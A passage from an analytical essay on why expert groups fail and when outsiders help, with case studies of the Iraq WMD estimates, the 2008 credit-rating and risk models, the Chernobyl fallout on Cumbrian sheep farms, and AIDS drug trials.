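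Blix later wrote that his private instinct at the time was that Iraq still had banned weapons. He shared the analysts' assumption, but his inspectors were collecting evidence that could correct it. They were useful more because they had access to the sites than because they thought differently.

### Who else was less wrong

Dissenters within the agencies were more accurate than the majority, each on a narrow subject. The Energy Department was right about the tubes but wrong about the nuclear programme. Air Force intelligence was right that Iraq's small drones were mainly for reconnaissance, not for spreading germs. INR did best. It found the evidence of a revived nuclear programme inadequate and called the reports about African uranium "highly dubious", but it still thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to maintain its nuclear capabilities. No agency formally dissented from the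 judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

Americans who read only the public version of the estimate saw much less of this disagreement. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words missing from the public version, including the opening phrase "We judge that". The public version mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but readers could not tell that these included the government's own centrifuge experts.

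In September and October 2002, Jonathan Landay and Warren Strobel of the newspaper chain Knight Ridder reported that intelligence officials, diplomats and military officers doubted the government's case for war, and that the agencies disagreed about the tubes. The two reporters knew less about centrifuges than the CIA did, but they talked to experts and officials below the top level, who were more sceptical than their superiors. Their reporting was accurate but did not stop the war. Larger newspapers gave the government's claims more prominence. The New York Times had put the tubes on its front page as evidence of a nuclear programme, and Knight Ridder owned no newspaper in Washington or New York.

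Foreign intelligence services were outsiders too, but they mostly made the same mistake. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, called it "a global intelligence failure", according to *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004). British intelligence was more cautious about the tubes, although it continued to believe that Iraq had sought African uranium. The services had swapped reports and even analysis without identifying their sources, so each could mistake the others' agreement for confirmation. That agreement was much weaker evidence than it appeared, because allies had often read the same reports.

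### Whether it was groupthink

The Senate Intelligence Committee named groupthink as a main cause and cited Janis. It found that the agencies had considered few alternatives, gathered information selectively and explained away evidence that did not fit. They had procedures for challenging assumptions, such as devil's advocates and "red teams" that argue the opposing case, but did not use them on this question. They also skipped their usual step of sending the draft estimate to a panel of outside experts, which the committee attributed to the short deadline. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, told the committee's staff that four senior intelligence officers had worked on this one and that this amounted to a "virtual peer review". He added that outside experts would only have been an "amen chorus" because nobody held a different view. In fact,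 two agencies dissented about the tubes in the estimate itself, though he may have been right about the experts he would have invited.

The WMD Commission put more weight on poor technique. It criticised the agencies for failing to check sources, shifting the burden of proof onto Iraq and hiding how thin their evidence was. In Britain, Lord Butler's review reached a similar verdict in July 2004. It found that Britain's intelligence in March 2002 was "insufficiently robust" to show that Iraq was breaking United Nations resolutions (Cordon, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'*). The review also warned that analysts who had underestimated Iraq before 1991 risked overcorrecting, so that worst-case guesses lost their caveats and became the prevailing wisdom.

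The political scientist Robert Jervis argued, in a 2006 article and then in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2011), that "groupthink" was the wrong name for this failure. Janis was describing small groups whose members meet often and value their unity. The people who judged Iraq's weapons worked in many separate agencies, and some of them fought bitterly over the tubes. But they shared the assumption that Saddam had not disarmed, which Jervis considered sensible. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had lied about his programmes, and had accepted years of crippling sanctions when he could apparently have ended them by cooperating. The truth, that he had disarmed and was concealing it, seemed much less likely. Jervis thought better analysts would have reached the same conclusion, but with less confidence.

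Jervis seems to be right that "groupthink" is the wrong name. This was mostly correlated error, which can arise without meetings or pressure to agree. The analyst who explained away the satellite picture of the wall was defending a belief, and there is little sign that she or her colleagues suppressed private doubts to preserve harmony. His second point holds better for some weapons than for others. On the chemical and biological programmes, even the WMD Commission blamed the analysts only for being so sure, not for suspecting Iraq. But the purpose of the tubes was a technical question that could have been answered at the time, and the Commission thought a fair reading of the evidence favoured rockets.

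Jervis also warned that inquiries judge a process by its result. In *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017), a review of Britain's later Chilcot inquiry, he pointed out that if Saddam had been running weapons programmes, few people would have noticed that the agencies had overrated their sources. Nobody has examined a correct estimate with the same care, so it is hard to know how unusual these faults were.

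### The dispute over political pressure

The Senate committee and the WMD Commission found no evidence that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions. The Commission questioned the analysts closely, and all of them said no political pressure had altered their judgments. The timing partly supports their account. The agencies began raising their estimates of Iraq's biological programme in 2000, before President Bush took office, and the CIA adopted its view of the tubes in 2001.

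Critics had good reasons to be dissatisfied with this answer. Analysts who bent under pressure might not admit it or even notice it. The Commission also had no authority to investigate how politicians had used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) wrote that the pressure on analysts in 2002 appeared "unusually intense", and the political scientist Joshua Rovner (2012) argued that pressure from policymakers had distorted the estimates. A separate Pentagon office also produced its own analysis of Iraq's links to terrorism.

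The Commission's own evidence shows that the atmosphere mattered. An Energy Department analyst denied that anyone had pressured the department, but admitted that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. An official who oversaw the estimate described a climate in which analysts had become convinced that war was inevitable. Jervis concluded that by the end of 2002, American intelligence officers knew the war would happen whatever they said, and had largely stopped doing serious, unbiased work. He conjectures that this explains why they ignored the inspectors.

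Foreign intelligence services and many opponents of the war also believed that Iraq had weapons, so pressure probably did not create that belief. It more likely removed caveats and discouraged second thoughts. This limits what an outside technical panel could have achieved. It might have settled the argument over the tubes, but the Security Council heard good technical evidence against the nuclear case on 7 March 2003, and the invasion still began 13 days later.

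### Alternative analysis since 2004

In December 2004, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which required the new director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that the agencies carried out alternative analysis where appropriate. The WMD Commission welcomed this but wanted to go further. It thought contrarian teams must be "licensed to be troublesome" and must not argue only for a more alarming view, as it said Team B, a group of outside critics of the CIA, had done in the 1970s. It also thought such teams would not be enough unless ordinary analysts tested alternatives as they worked.

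Agencies teach a technique for this purpose called the analysis of competing hypotheses, devised by Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. Analysts list the explanations along one side of a table and the evidence along the other, and mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation. They then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most for it.

Tests of this technique have been discouraging, although it sounds like a good remedy for what happened with the tubes. In 2018, the psychologists David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami gave a problem with known probabilities to intelligence analysts, some of whom had just been trained in the technique. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final answers were slightly less accurate. A 2016 RAND study found that the agencies had made little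 effort to measure whether such techniques worked. In the sample it reviewed, papers that used them generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes. That is useful to policymakers, but it does not show that the papers' conclusions were more accurate.

These results don't rule out other kinds of challenge. Mandel's experiment tested individuals on a short, artificial problem, and nobody can rerun a real intelligence estimate with and without a red team. The experiments on dissent suggest that a sincere opponent does more good than someone following a procedure. In 2002 the agencies already had such opponents at the Energy Department and INR.

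Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61%. They would have helped much less with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, because averaging cannot remove an assumption that all the analysts share.

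## Case report: financial risk models before 2008

Before 2008, banks, rating agencies and investors shared a mistaken assumption, as the intelligence agencies had about Iraq. They thought American house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. They put this assumption into their formulas as a number, so anyone can calculate how much damage an error in it could do. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put the losses from the crisis at $1.4 trillion.

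### Value at risk

Value at risk is an estimate of how much a bank could lose on a bad day. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $1 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose less than $1 million on 99 days out of 100. In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's director for financial stability, Haldane (2009) traces the measure to the stock market crash of 1987. In 1989, JP Morgan's chairman asked for a report every afternoon on how much the bank could lose the next day.

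Value at risk doesn't measure how large the loss could be on the hundredth day. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) points out that value at risk can be $1 million whether the worst possible loss is $1.1 million or $100 million. A bank can lower its reported risk by making trades that almost never lose money but are ruinous when they do.

The estimate also depends on the years of data used. Haldane found that Britain's economic growth had varied more than four times as much since 1857 as it did from 1998 to 2007, the decade that supplied much of the models' data. When he extended the data for a group of British banks to include the crisis, their value at risk rose by almost 60% on average. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs' finance chief said the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If daily losses followed a bell curve,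 a loss of even 7.26 standard deviations would happen about once in the age of the universe, so it is much more likely that the model was wrong.

### Two loans

Banks turned mortgages into securities by pooling them and selling claims on the pool that were paid in order of priority. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain this with two loans. Each repays $1 or nothing, with a 10% chance of default. A bank sells two claims on the pair. The junior claim pays nothing if either loan defaults, while the senior claim pays nothing only if both do.

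If the defaults are independent, both loans default with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the bank has made a fairly safe claim out of two risky loans. If the defaults have a correlation of r, the probability is

0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09r

| Correlation between the loans | Risk of the senior claim | Risk of the junior claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
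| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two risks always add up to 20%, so correlation leaves the expected loss on the loans unchanged. It shifts some of that loss from the junior claim to the senior one, held by the investor who paid for safety. A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles that investor's risk.

### The Gaussian copula

A real pool held far more than two loans, and analysts had to estimate how many might default together. The standard tool was a formula called the Gaussian copula. It gives each borrower an imaginary score from a bell curve, and the borrower defaults if the score falls below a cut-off. For a borrower with a 5% chance of default, the cut-off is 1.64 standard deviations below the average. Part of each score is the same for everyone and represents shared conditions, like the state of the economy. The rest represents chance events that affect only that borrower. The correlation between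 scores sets how much weight the shared part gets. A computer draws the scores thousands of times and counts the defaults each time.

Suppose a very large pool contains securities that each have a 5% chance of default over ten years, and a claim on the pool loses money only if more than half of them default. The copula puts the claim's risk of loss at 0.13% if the correlation is 0.3, and at 3.3% if it is 0.8. In the historical default rates that Fitch, one of the three main rating agencies, used for its ratings, the lower risk would correspond to a triple-A, the top rating, and the higher risk to a BBB, two steps above speculative grade.

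Banks then repeated the process by pooling the middle-ranking claims from many mortgage pools and selling new claims on them, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each, with a correlation of 0.2 between defaults in the same pool. The original senior claims kept nearly all of their value when the assumptions changed, but the repackaged claims were far more fragile. One that started with a triple-A rating fell deep into the speculative grades when the correlation within pools rose to 0.4. When each bond's chance of default rose from 5% to 10%, the same claim lost half of its expected payoff. The simulation understates the risk because it treats defaults in different pools as unrelated, whereas American mortgage pools all depended on the same national housing market.

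Misjudging one company's bond is usually a single mistake, but the rating agencies applied similar correlation assumptions to many CDOs, so a nationwide fall in house prices exposed the error in all of them at once. Standard & Poor's also greatly underestimated how often the mortgage securities in the CDOs would default. The table shows the record of the securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Original rating | Assumed defaults within three years | Actual defaults by July 2009 |
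|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

Few of the triple-A mortgage securities had defaulted by then, but the CDOs made from BBB securities were mostly ruined. Merrill Lynch created 30 triple-A claims on such CDOs in 2007, and 27 were later downgraded to junk.

### A calculation that was nobody's job

The default figures come from *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011), a study based mainly on 87 interviews. MacKenzie, a sociologist, also traced the origin of the agencies' correlation assumption. When Standard & Poor's released its copula software in 2001, it assumed a correlation of 0.3 between companies in the same industry, partly because this produced ratings similar to those from its older rules. It used 0.3 for mortgage securities too, and Moody's used a similar figure.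 At the time 0.3 looked cautious. One estimate based on losses on American mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002 was only 0.06, but house prices had been rising in those years.

At each agency, one group rated the mortgage securities and another rated the CDOs made from them. The first group gave credit for diversification because each security contained mortgages from across the country. The second group accepted those ratings, treated the securities much like company bonds, and gave credit for diversification again. But the first pooling had already removed most of the local risk. The remaining risk was mainly that of a national slump, which more pooling could not reduce.

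In about 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency were curious about the correlation and calculated it from the underlying mortgages, getting about 0.8. They were not responsible for rating these CDOs at the time and knew their method was crude, so they never wrote it up. Another interviewee told MacKenzie that even a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs built from middle-ranking mortgage claims unprofitable.

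The division of labour at the rating agencies seems to have mattered in its own right, apart from the fees they earned. The agencies also earned fees from CDOs made out of other CDOs of company debt, but a single group rated both layers of those and traced the risk down to the individual companies. The figure of 0.8 rests on an interviewee's memory, and people from a rating agency had reason to remember that somebody there got it right. If the memory is accurate, the agency needed someone whose job covered both halves of the calculation to find the error, and that person did not have to be an outsider.

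### When every firm makes the same mistake

The copula measured the correlation between loans, but not how likely the banks that relied on it were to get into trouble together. If one bank misjudges its mortgages, others can buy its assets, but there may be no buyers if they have all made the same misjudgment.

Firms had many reasons to think alike. JP Morgan published its risk models in the 1990s, and *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) describes how modellers took their methods with them when they moved between banks. By 2004, all three main rating agencies had largely switched to copula software for CDOs. In one survey, about three-quarters of American fund managers could buy only securities above a minimum rating. An investor who consulted two agencies and a bank therefore got much less than three independent opinions.

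Daníelsson and colleagues argued that this similarity created a further danger because a risk forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can change what it predicts. When prices fall, every bank's model estimates a higher risk, so the banks all sell, and prices fall further. In October 1998 the dollar dropped from 131 to 112 yen in two days, as traders who had all made the same bet tried to exit at once. Responding to a request for comments on the draft of Basel II, a set of international banking rules, Daníelsson and colleagues warned that the rules would push banks toward similar models and relied too heavily on credit ratings. Daníelsson (2003) repeated the warning two years later, but regulators adopted Basel II in 2004 with both features.

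Basel II had barely taken effect when the crisis began, and American banks had not yet adopted it, so it cannot have been a main cause. But regulators had been encouraging the use of value at risk since the late 1990s. Haldane found that prices of different assets moved together much more closely once the crisis started. When he recalculated the British banks' value at risk assuming that other banks were also in trouble, the typical figure rose by about 40%.

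Some banks and investors avoided this mistake. In about 2006, Goldman Sachs began modelling CDOs from the mortgage securities inside them and got much more pessimistic results than the usual method gave. Goldman, Deutsche Bank and the hedge fund manager John Paulson bought insurance against mortgage defaults, and Paulson's fund made about $15 billion in 2007. But these bets did not correct anyone's estimates at first. The firms that built CDOs willingly sold the insurance, because they could use the premiums to create new CDOs without finding more mortgages. The bets therefore increased the eventual losses. Citigroup wrote off $34.1 billion on CDOs, and the insurer AIG wrote off $33.2 billion on insurance it had sold against CDO losses.

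### Whether the bankers believed it

Some evidence supports the common view that the bankers knew the mortgages were bad and sold them anyway. Companies that issued securities paid for the ratings, and structured products such as CDOs brought in 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006. That December, a manager at one rating agency wrote to a colleague that he hoped they would be "wealthy and retired" before the CDO market collapsed.

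Haldane tells a story about stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined crisis. A few years before the real crisis, British officials asked a group of bankers why the crises in their tests were so mild. The others looked at their shoes as one banker answered that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test. In a crisis that bad, the staff would lose their bonuses and probably their jobs whatever the test had found, and the government would have to rescue the bank.

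In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested what people in the business believed by looking at how they bought and sold their own homes. They took the names of 400 managers from the guest list of a 2006 conference on mortgage securities and similar products, and traced their homes through public records. For comparison, they also traced the homes of 400 analysts who covered company shares and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. Managers who expected a crash should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

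They did neither. In 2005, the managers bought 12 second homes or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The difference from the analysts remained clear after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for already owning several homes, though the difference from the lawyers could have been due to chance. The managers' incomes had risen faster than the analysts', which might have encouraged them to buy, but they also sold many of these homes soon after the crash. Over the decade, their property investments did worse than those of either comparison group.

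This is good evidence that most of these managers did not see the crash coming. It is weaker evidence about their bosses. The managers may also have known that particular subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) were bad while still expecting house prices in general to hold up. Cheng and colleagues also note that bad incentives can distort beliefs. A manager whose bonus depends on rising house prices has little reason to look for evidence that they will fall, and may sincerely fail to find it. In a preliminary 2012 version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues reported that property lawyers, who knew the housing market but did not work in mortgage finance, did better with their own homes than the managers did.

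Incentives and ignorance probably both contributed to the failure. Declining standards at the rating agencies explain only part of it. MacKenzie cites an estimate that, for mortgage pools of the same quality, the share of securities rated below triple-A fell by about a fifth between mid-2005 and mid-2007. But for most ratings, the actual default rate was more than a hundred times what Standard & Poor's had assumed.

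An investor exposed the assumption about house prices by asking a few simple questions, without needing a better model. On a conference call in March 2007, the investor, from the fund manager First Pacific Advisors, asked Fitch what its model assumed. Fitch said the model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year. It said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would break down completely if they fell by 1% or 2% a year. Losses might then reach the securities rated AA or AAA. But by 2007 banks had already sold most of the securities, and First Pacific had no power over the ratings.

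### Economists at the IMF and the Federal Reserve

The IMF's job included warning governments about crises, so its staff were outside reviewers of the countries they visited. In 2011, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office published a review of their work from 2004 to 2007. It found "a high degree of groupthink" among a close-knit group of economists who thought a major crisis in a rich country unlikely and trusted markets to correct themselves. The office cited Janis, but it mainly used "groupthink" to mean that people with the same training never questioned their shared framework, which is closer to correlated error.

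The review also found that staff were reluctant to challenge the American and British authorities, who had better data and large numbers of highly qualified economists. Although the IMF was formally independent of these governments, it repeated their confidence in their own banks. Staff also saw little reward for contrarian views. The evaluation office recommended that the IMF regularly invite distinguished outside analysts into its senior discussions.

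In *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), the sociologist Neil Fligstein and colleagues studied transcripts of the meetings at which the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, sets interest rates. The transcripts record what officials said at the time, so the study didn't have to rely on faulty memories, as most inquiries do. The officials discussed the falling housing market but tended to interpret bad news in reassuring ways. They thought mainly in terms of macroeconomics, which did little to explain how losses from foreclosures could spread through mortgage securities to the banks. In December 2007, the month a recession began, the Fed's staff were still not forecasting one.

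When Queen Elizabeth visited the London School of Economics in November 2008, she asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. The British Academy gathered experts to discuss her question and replied in July 2009 that many people had foreseen a crisis, but nobody had predicted its exact form, timing and severity. The Academy blamed "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" to understand the risks to the system as a whole. One large bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but each was watching a small part of the system. Ten other economists wrote to the Queen a few weeks later and complained that the Academy had overlooked their profession's narrow training, which favoured mathematical technique over knowledge of real institutions and history. Both explanations fit what happened at the rating agencies.

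### The people who warned

The best-known warning came from Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, in August 2005. He was speaking at the annual conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, which that year celebrated Alan Greenspan's long career as head of the Federal Reserve. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan argued that bonuses rewarded managers for taking risks that paid off in most years and were disastrous in a few. Banks also kept some of the risk they claimed to have sold. He said that if banks lost confidence in each other, lending between them could freeze and cause a full-blown crisis, which is close to what happened two years later.

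Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's basic premise misguided, and other speakers defended Greenspan's record. Rajan did not work for a bank or the Federal Reserve, but he was an eminent economist speaking to other economists, with the data and standing to be heard. He was an internal dissenter at the IMF, but its evaluation office found that even there his warning did not affect the staff's work or the main reports.

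Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, had given a more general warning at the same conference in 2003. *Whither Monetary and Financial Stability?* argued that debt and property prices could rise to dangerous levels even while inflation stayed low, and that central banks might need to raise interest rates to restrain them. Most central bankers preferred to wait for a bubble to burst and then cut rates. They had a reasonable argument, since nobody can be sure that high prices are a bubble, and raising rates by mistake puts people out of work.

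Others were further from the centre. Daníelsson and colleagues were mostly university researchers, and the Basel regulators had at least asked for comments. MacKenzie's *Safer than Safe* describes Gillian Tett's team at the Financial Times as the only mainstream journalists who covered credit derivatives, which include CDOs, in any detail before the crisis. Tett, trained as an anthropologist, saw the danger, though not perfectly.

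These people were harder to pick out at the time than they are now, because many others were giving warnings that turned out to be wrong. The economist Nouriel Roubini became famous for telling an audience at the IMF in 2006 that a housing crash would cause a recession. A year earlier, he and Brad Setser had warned that foreign lenders might soon abandon the dollar, but they did not. The IMF had also warned repeatedly about a disorderly fall in the dollar, but the dollar rose in the panic of 2008.

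Even a good forecaster of rare events can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a crisis begins in one year out of 25, and a forecaster warns of 80% of crises but also gives warnings in 15% of other years. Only about 18% of the warnings will come before a crisis. An official who ignored them all would be right more than four times out of five, but could still be making a serious mistake, because one crisis may do far more harm than several unnecessary precautions.

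Officials could have acted on Rajan's warning without first deciding whether he was right. They could have tested his claim that banks still held much of the risk by requiring the banks to report which CDOs they held. They could also have asked the rating agencies what would happen if house prices fell, as an investor did in 2007. If the warning had been false, these checks would have wasted little time or money.

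## When outsiders corrected experts and when they misled them

One flaw in the case for outsiders is that people study the Challenger launch, the intelligence on Iraq and the 2008 crisis because the experts failed. Researchers call this selection on the outcome, and it can make a harmless habit look dangerous.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 expert groups show symptoms of groupthink, and that the symptoms make no difference to their decisions.

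| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with symptoms | 8 | 72 |
| Groups without symptoms | 2 | 18 |

One in ten groups failed, both among those with symptoms of groupthink and among those without. An investigator who looked only at the ten failures would find symptoms in eight of them and might well blame groupthink. To see that the failure rates were equal, the investigator would also have to examine the successes, which governments rarely investigate.

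Cases involving outsiders are also remembered for how they turned out. Rajan's warning about the banks is famous because a crisis followed it. A fair sample would include close-knit groups that decided well, outsiders whom the experts rightly ignored, and outsiders whom people wrongly believed. Janis did include two groups that decided well, but he chose them himself.

Hindsight bias makes the problem worse, because people who know how something turned out think it was more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different endings, most of them false, and asked how likely each ending had been. People tended to rate the ending they had heard as more likely than people who had heard none did. Anyone who knows that Challenger broke apart will probably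 find Boisjoly's warning more convincing than it seemed at the time. Forecasts written in advance, such as those about AI, avoid this bias, but few outsiders in the historical cases left any.

### Contests open to anyone

Some researchers have counted outsiders' failures as well as their successes in a given setting. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that 26 companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website where anyone could compete to solve them for a prize. The companies' own laboratories had failed to solve most of these problems, sometimes after years of work. Outsiders solved 49 of the 166, or about 30%.

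Jeppesen and Lakhani then asked people who had submitted solutions to rate how far each problem lay from their own field, on a scale from 1 to 7. The odds of winning rose by 3.3% with each point of distance. This evidence is fairly weak, since a result that strong would arise by chance about one time in 20, but it is still surprising that specialists in the field had no advantage.

About 65% of the outsiders surveyed had PhDs, and most winners had adapted a solution that they or somebody else had already developed. Each problem attracted about ten submissions on average, and fewer than one submission in 20 won a prize. The companies could tolerate so many failures because they had said in advance what a solution must do, and could check each submission without knowing who had sent it.

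Selection on the outcome affects this study too. The companies posted problems that their own specialists couldn't solve, so the obvious methods from the field had probably failed already. The results show that scientists from other disciplines can help when insiders know they are stuck. They provide little evidence about problems that insiders wrongly believe they have solved, which are the main worry with groupthink.

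### After a leading scientist dies

The death of a field's leader is a better natural experiment, because it can happen whether or not the field has gone wrong. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. They compared the small fields these scientists had worked in with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive.

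After a scientist died, the number of papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Most of the increase came from scientists who had done little or no work in the field before. Their papers addressed the field's central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and many were influential. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the most-cited 1% of the literature rose by about 38%, while the number in the less-cited half hardly changed.

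The dead scientists do not seem to have kept newcomers out deliberately. Only three of the 452 had sat on the main government funding panels in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge such a prominent figure. Fewer newcomers also seem to have entered when the scientist's collaborators controlled funding or worked together closely.

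This is good evidence that a dominant insider can discourage useful outsiders without silencing anyone, but it doesn't show that the dominant scientists were wrong. The newcomers mostly added to earlier work without overturning it, and citations measure influence, not truth. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so their old fields lost some of the work that the new ones gained. All of the fields were in the life sciences, where small teams can start work on a new topic fairly cheaply, whereas outsiders who want to study the most capable AI systems may need a company's permission.

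### Outsiders as judges

Outsiders have a less encouraging record in reviewing other people's work than in solving problems. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 research proposals to each of 142 evaluators, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities.

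Evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, with a gap of about one point between the closest and most distant evaluators. This contradicts the common suspicion that experts go easy on their own field, though these experts were judging anonymous proposals and had no product to sell. Boudreau and colleagues think the specialists saw more of the flaws, which would mean that outsiders gave higher scores partly because they knew less. The researchers could not observe the proposals' true quality, but they found signs that specialists were better at telling the strongest proposals apart.

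The most novel proposals also got lower scores. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, so some of those proposals may have been worse. But the penalty was no smaller among evaluators from distant fields. Replacing the specialists with outsiders would mainly have made the panel more lenient, without reducing the penalty for novelty.

### Sheep farmers and the Chernobyl fallout

In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. The government first said there was no risk, then in June banned the sale of sheep from the affected areas for three weeks. More than 9,000 British farms and 4 million sheep came under restrictions, and the last ended in 2012, 26 years later (Nisbet 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*).

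The three-week forecast was reasonable if the sheep took in no more caesium. Lambs lose half the caesium in their bodies about every 12 days. Early samples of lamb contained 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram, and the limit was 1,000. At that rate the meat would have been under the limit in a week and at about 450 after three weeks. But the scientists had assumed that the soil would bind the caesium, as lowland clay soils do. The hills were mostly acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so it passed into the new grass and back into the sheep.

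The sociologist Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), interviewed the Cumbrian farmers about their dealings with the scientists. He found that the farmers knew several things the scientists did not:

- Hill sheep are used to roaming over open land and lose condition if someone fences them in. The scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would reduce their caesium. The farmers said this would ruin the experiment, and the scientists later abandoned it for that reason.
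- Valley grass is scarce. Officials advised farmers to keep lambs on the cleaner valley pasture for longer, but the flocks would have stripped it within days and left too little for later.
- The measurements were shaky. One farmer watched 13 or 14 of his sheep fail the radiation test, and then saw all but three of them pass when the official tried again.

None of this corrected the most expensive mistake, which was about the chemistry of peat, a subject the farmers had no special knowledge of. Some ecologists did, and they told Wynne that the government had ignored their warnings at the time. Farmers were needed to correct the experiment and the grazing advice, but correcting the forecast required an expert from another discipline.

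Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site that had a serious fire in 1957. Scientists rejected this because the mixture of caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were partly right, but mainly because decades of official secrecy had made them distrust the site. Such distrust is sometimes a useful guide, but it would have made them suspicious even if none of the caesium had come from Sellafield.

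Nisbet, a specialist in radiation protection, describes how relations improved once farmers helped with the monitoring and local scientists admitted what they did not know. But consultation didn't end the restrictions quickly. For two decades the farmers and other interested groups mostly preferred to keep the existing tests, which reassured customers. The restrictions ended after experts calculated how much radiation people would get from eating the lamb, instead of asking whether each sheep was over the limit. The highest estimated dose was about a fifth of the benchmark in international guidance.

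Wynne's study clearly illustrates the selection problem. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a critical review in Times Higher Education of a book that included the case, pointed out that the researchers interviewed people after a local problem had arisen. Farmers elsewhere may have rejected sound advice without any sociologist writing about it. A case from Cumbria's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic has the same problem, since people remember it because officials got it wrong. In *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic*, a local interviewee describes officials searching by helicopter for half a million sheep that did not exist. The officials were relying on an old June count, which was too high for May.

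### AIDS activists and drug trials

In the late 1980s, American AIDS patients and their supporters challenged how researchers tested new drugs. The sociologist Steven Epstein told their story in *Impure Science* (1996). Researchers wanted strict entry rules, and many trials compared a drug with a placebo and restricted what other medicines participants could take. This is a sensible way to isolate a drug's effect if everyone follows the rules.

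The activists knew that many participants did not follow the rules of drug trials. Dying patients who had no other treatment joined a trial to get the drug. Some had their capsules analysed to find out whether they were taking a placebo. Others shared pills with each other so that everyone would get at least some of the real drug, or secretly took prohibited medicines.

This was a scientific problem as well as an ethical one. Suppose a drug cuts deaths during a trial from 20% to 10%. If 30% of the placebo group secretly obtain the drug, deaths in that group fall to 17%, and the difference between the groups shrinks from ten percentage points to seven. The researchers would then need nearly twice as many patients to detect it equally reliably. The activists argued that if trials loosened their entry rules and let patients take other essential medicines, patients would have less reason to cheat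 and the results would apply to ordinary patients.

Leading activists taught themselves virology and statistics, and some had help from a retired chemist who had joined ACT UP, the best-known activist group. They found allies among biostatisticians, some of whom already thought medical trials were too restrictive. In 1990 a group of these statisticians recommended more flexible AIDS trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and activists began to join the committees of the government's main AIDS trial network. As with the ecologists in Cumbria, some experts already agreed with part of the outsiders' case, but here those experts had influence over how trials were run.

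The activists were much less reliable about which drugs worked. Some promoted treatments that turned out to be useless, and in 1989 a San Francisco group ran its own trial of compound Q, a drug derived from a Chinese plant, which never became an accepted treatment. They also disagreed among themselves. Many had campaigned for faster drug approval, but in 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, infuriated other activists by asking regulators to require a large trial before approving a new drug called saquinavir. The activists knew how patients behaved in trials, but none of them could tell from that whether a particular drug would save lives.

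### Team B and the Pentagon office

In 1976 the director of the CIA, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts write a rival assessment of Soviet military strength. There was a reasonable case for this, because American intelligence had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s. The outsiders, known as Team B, saw the same classified evidence as the agency's analysts. Two of their three panels dealt with technical questions and drew much less criticism than the third, where Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the assessment of Soviet intentions.

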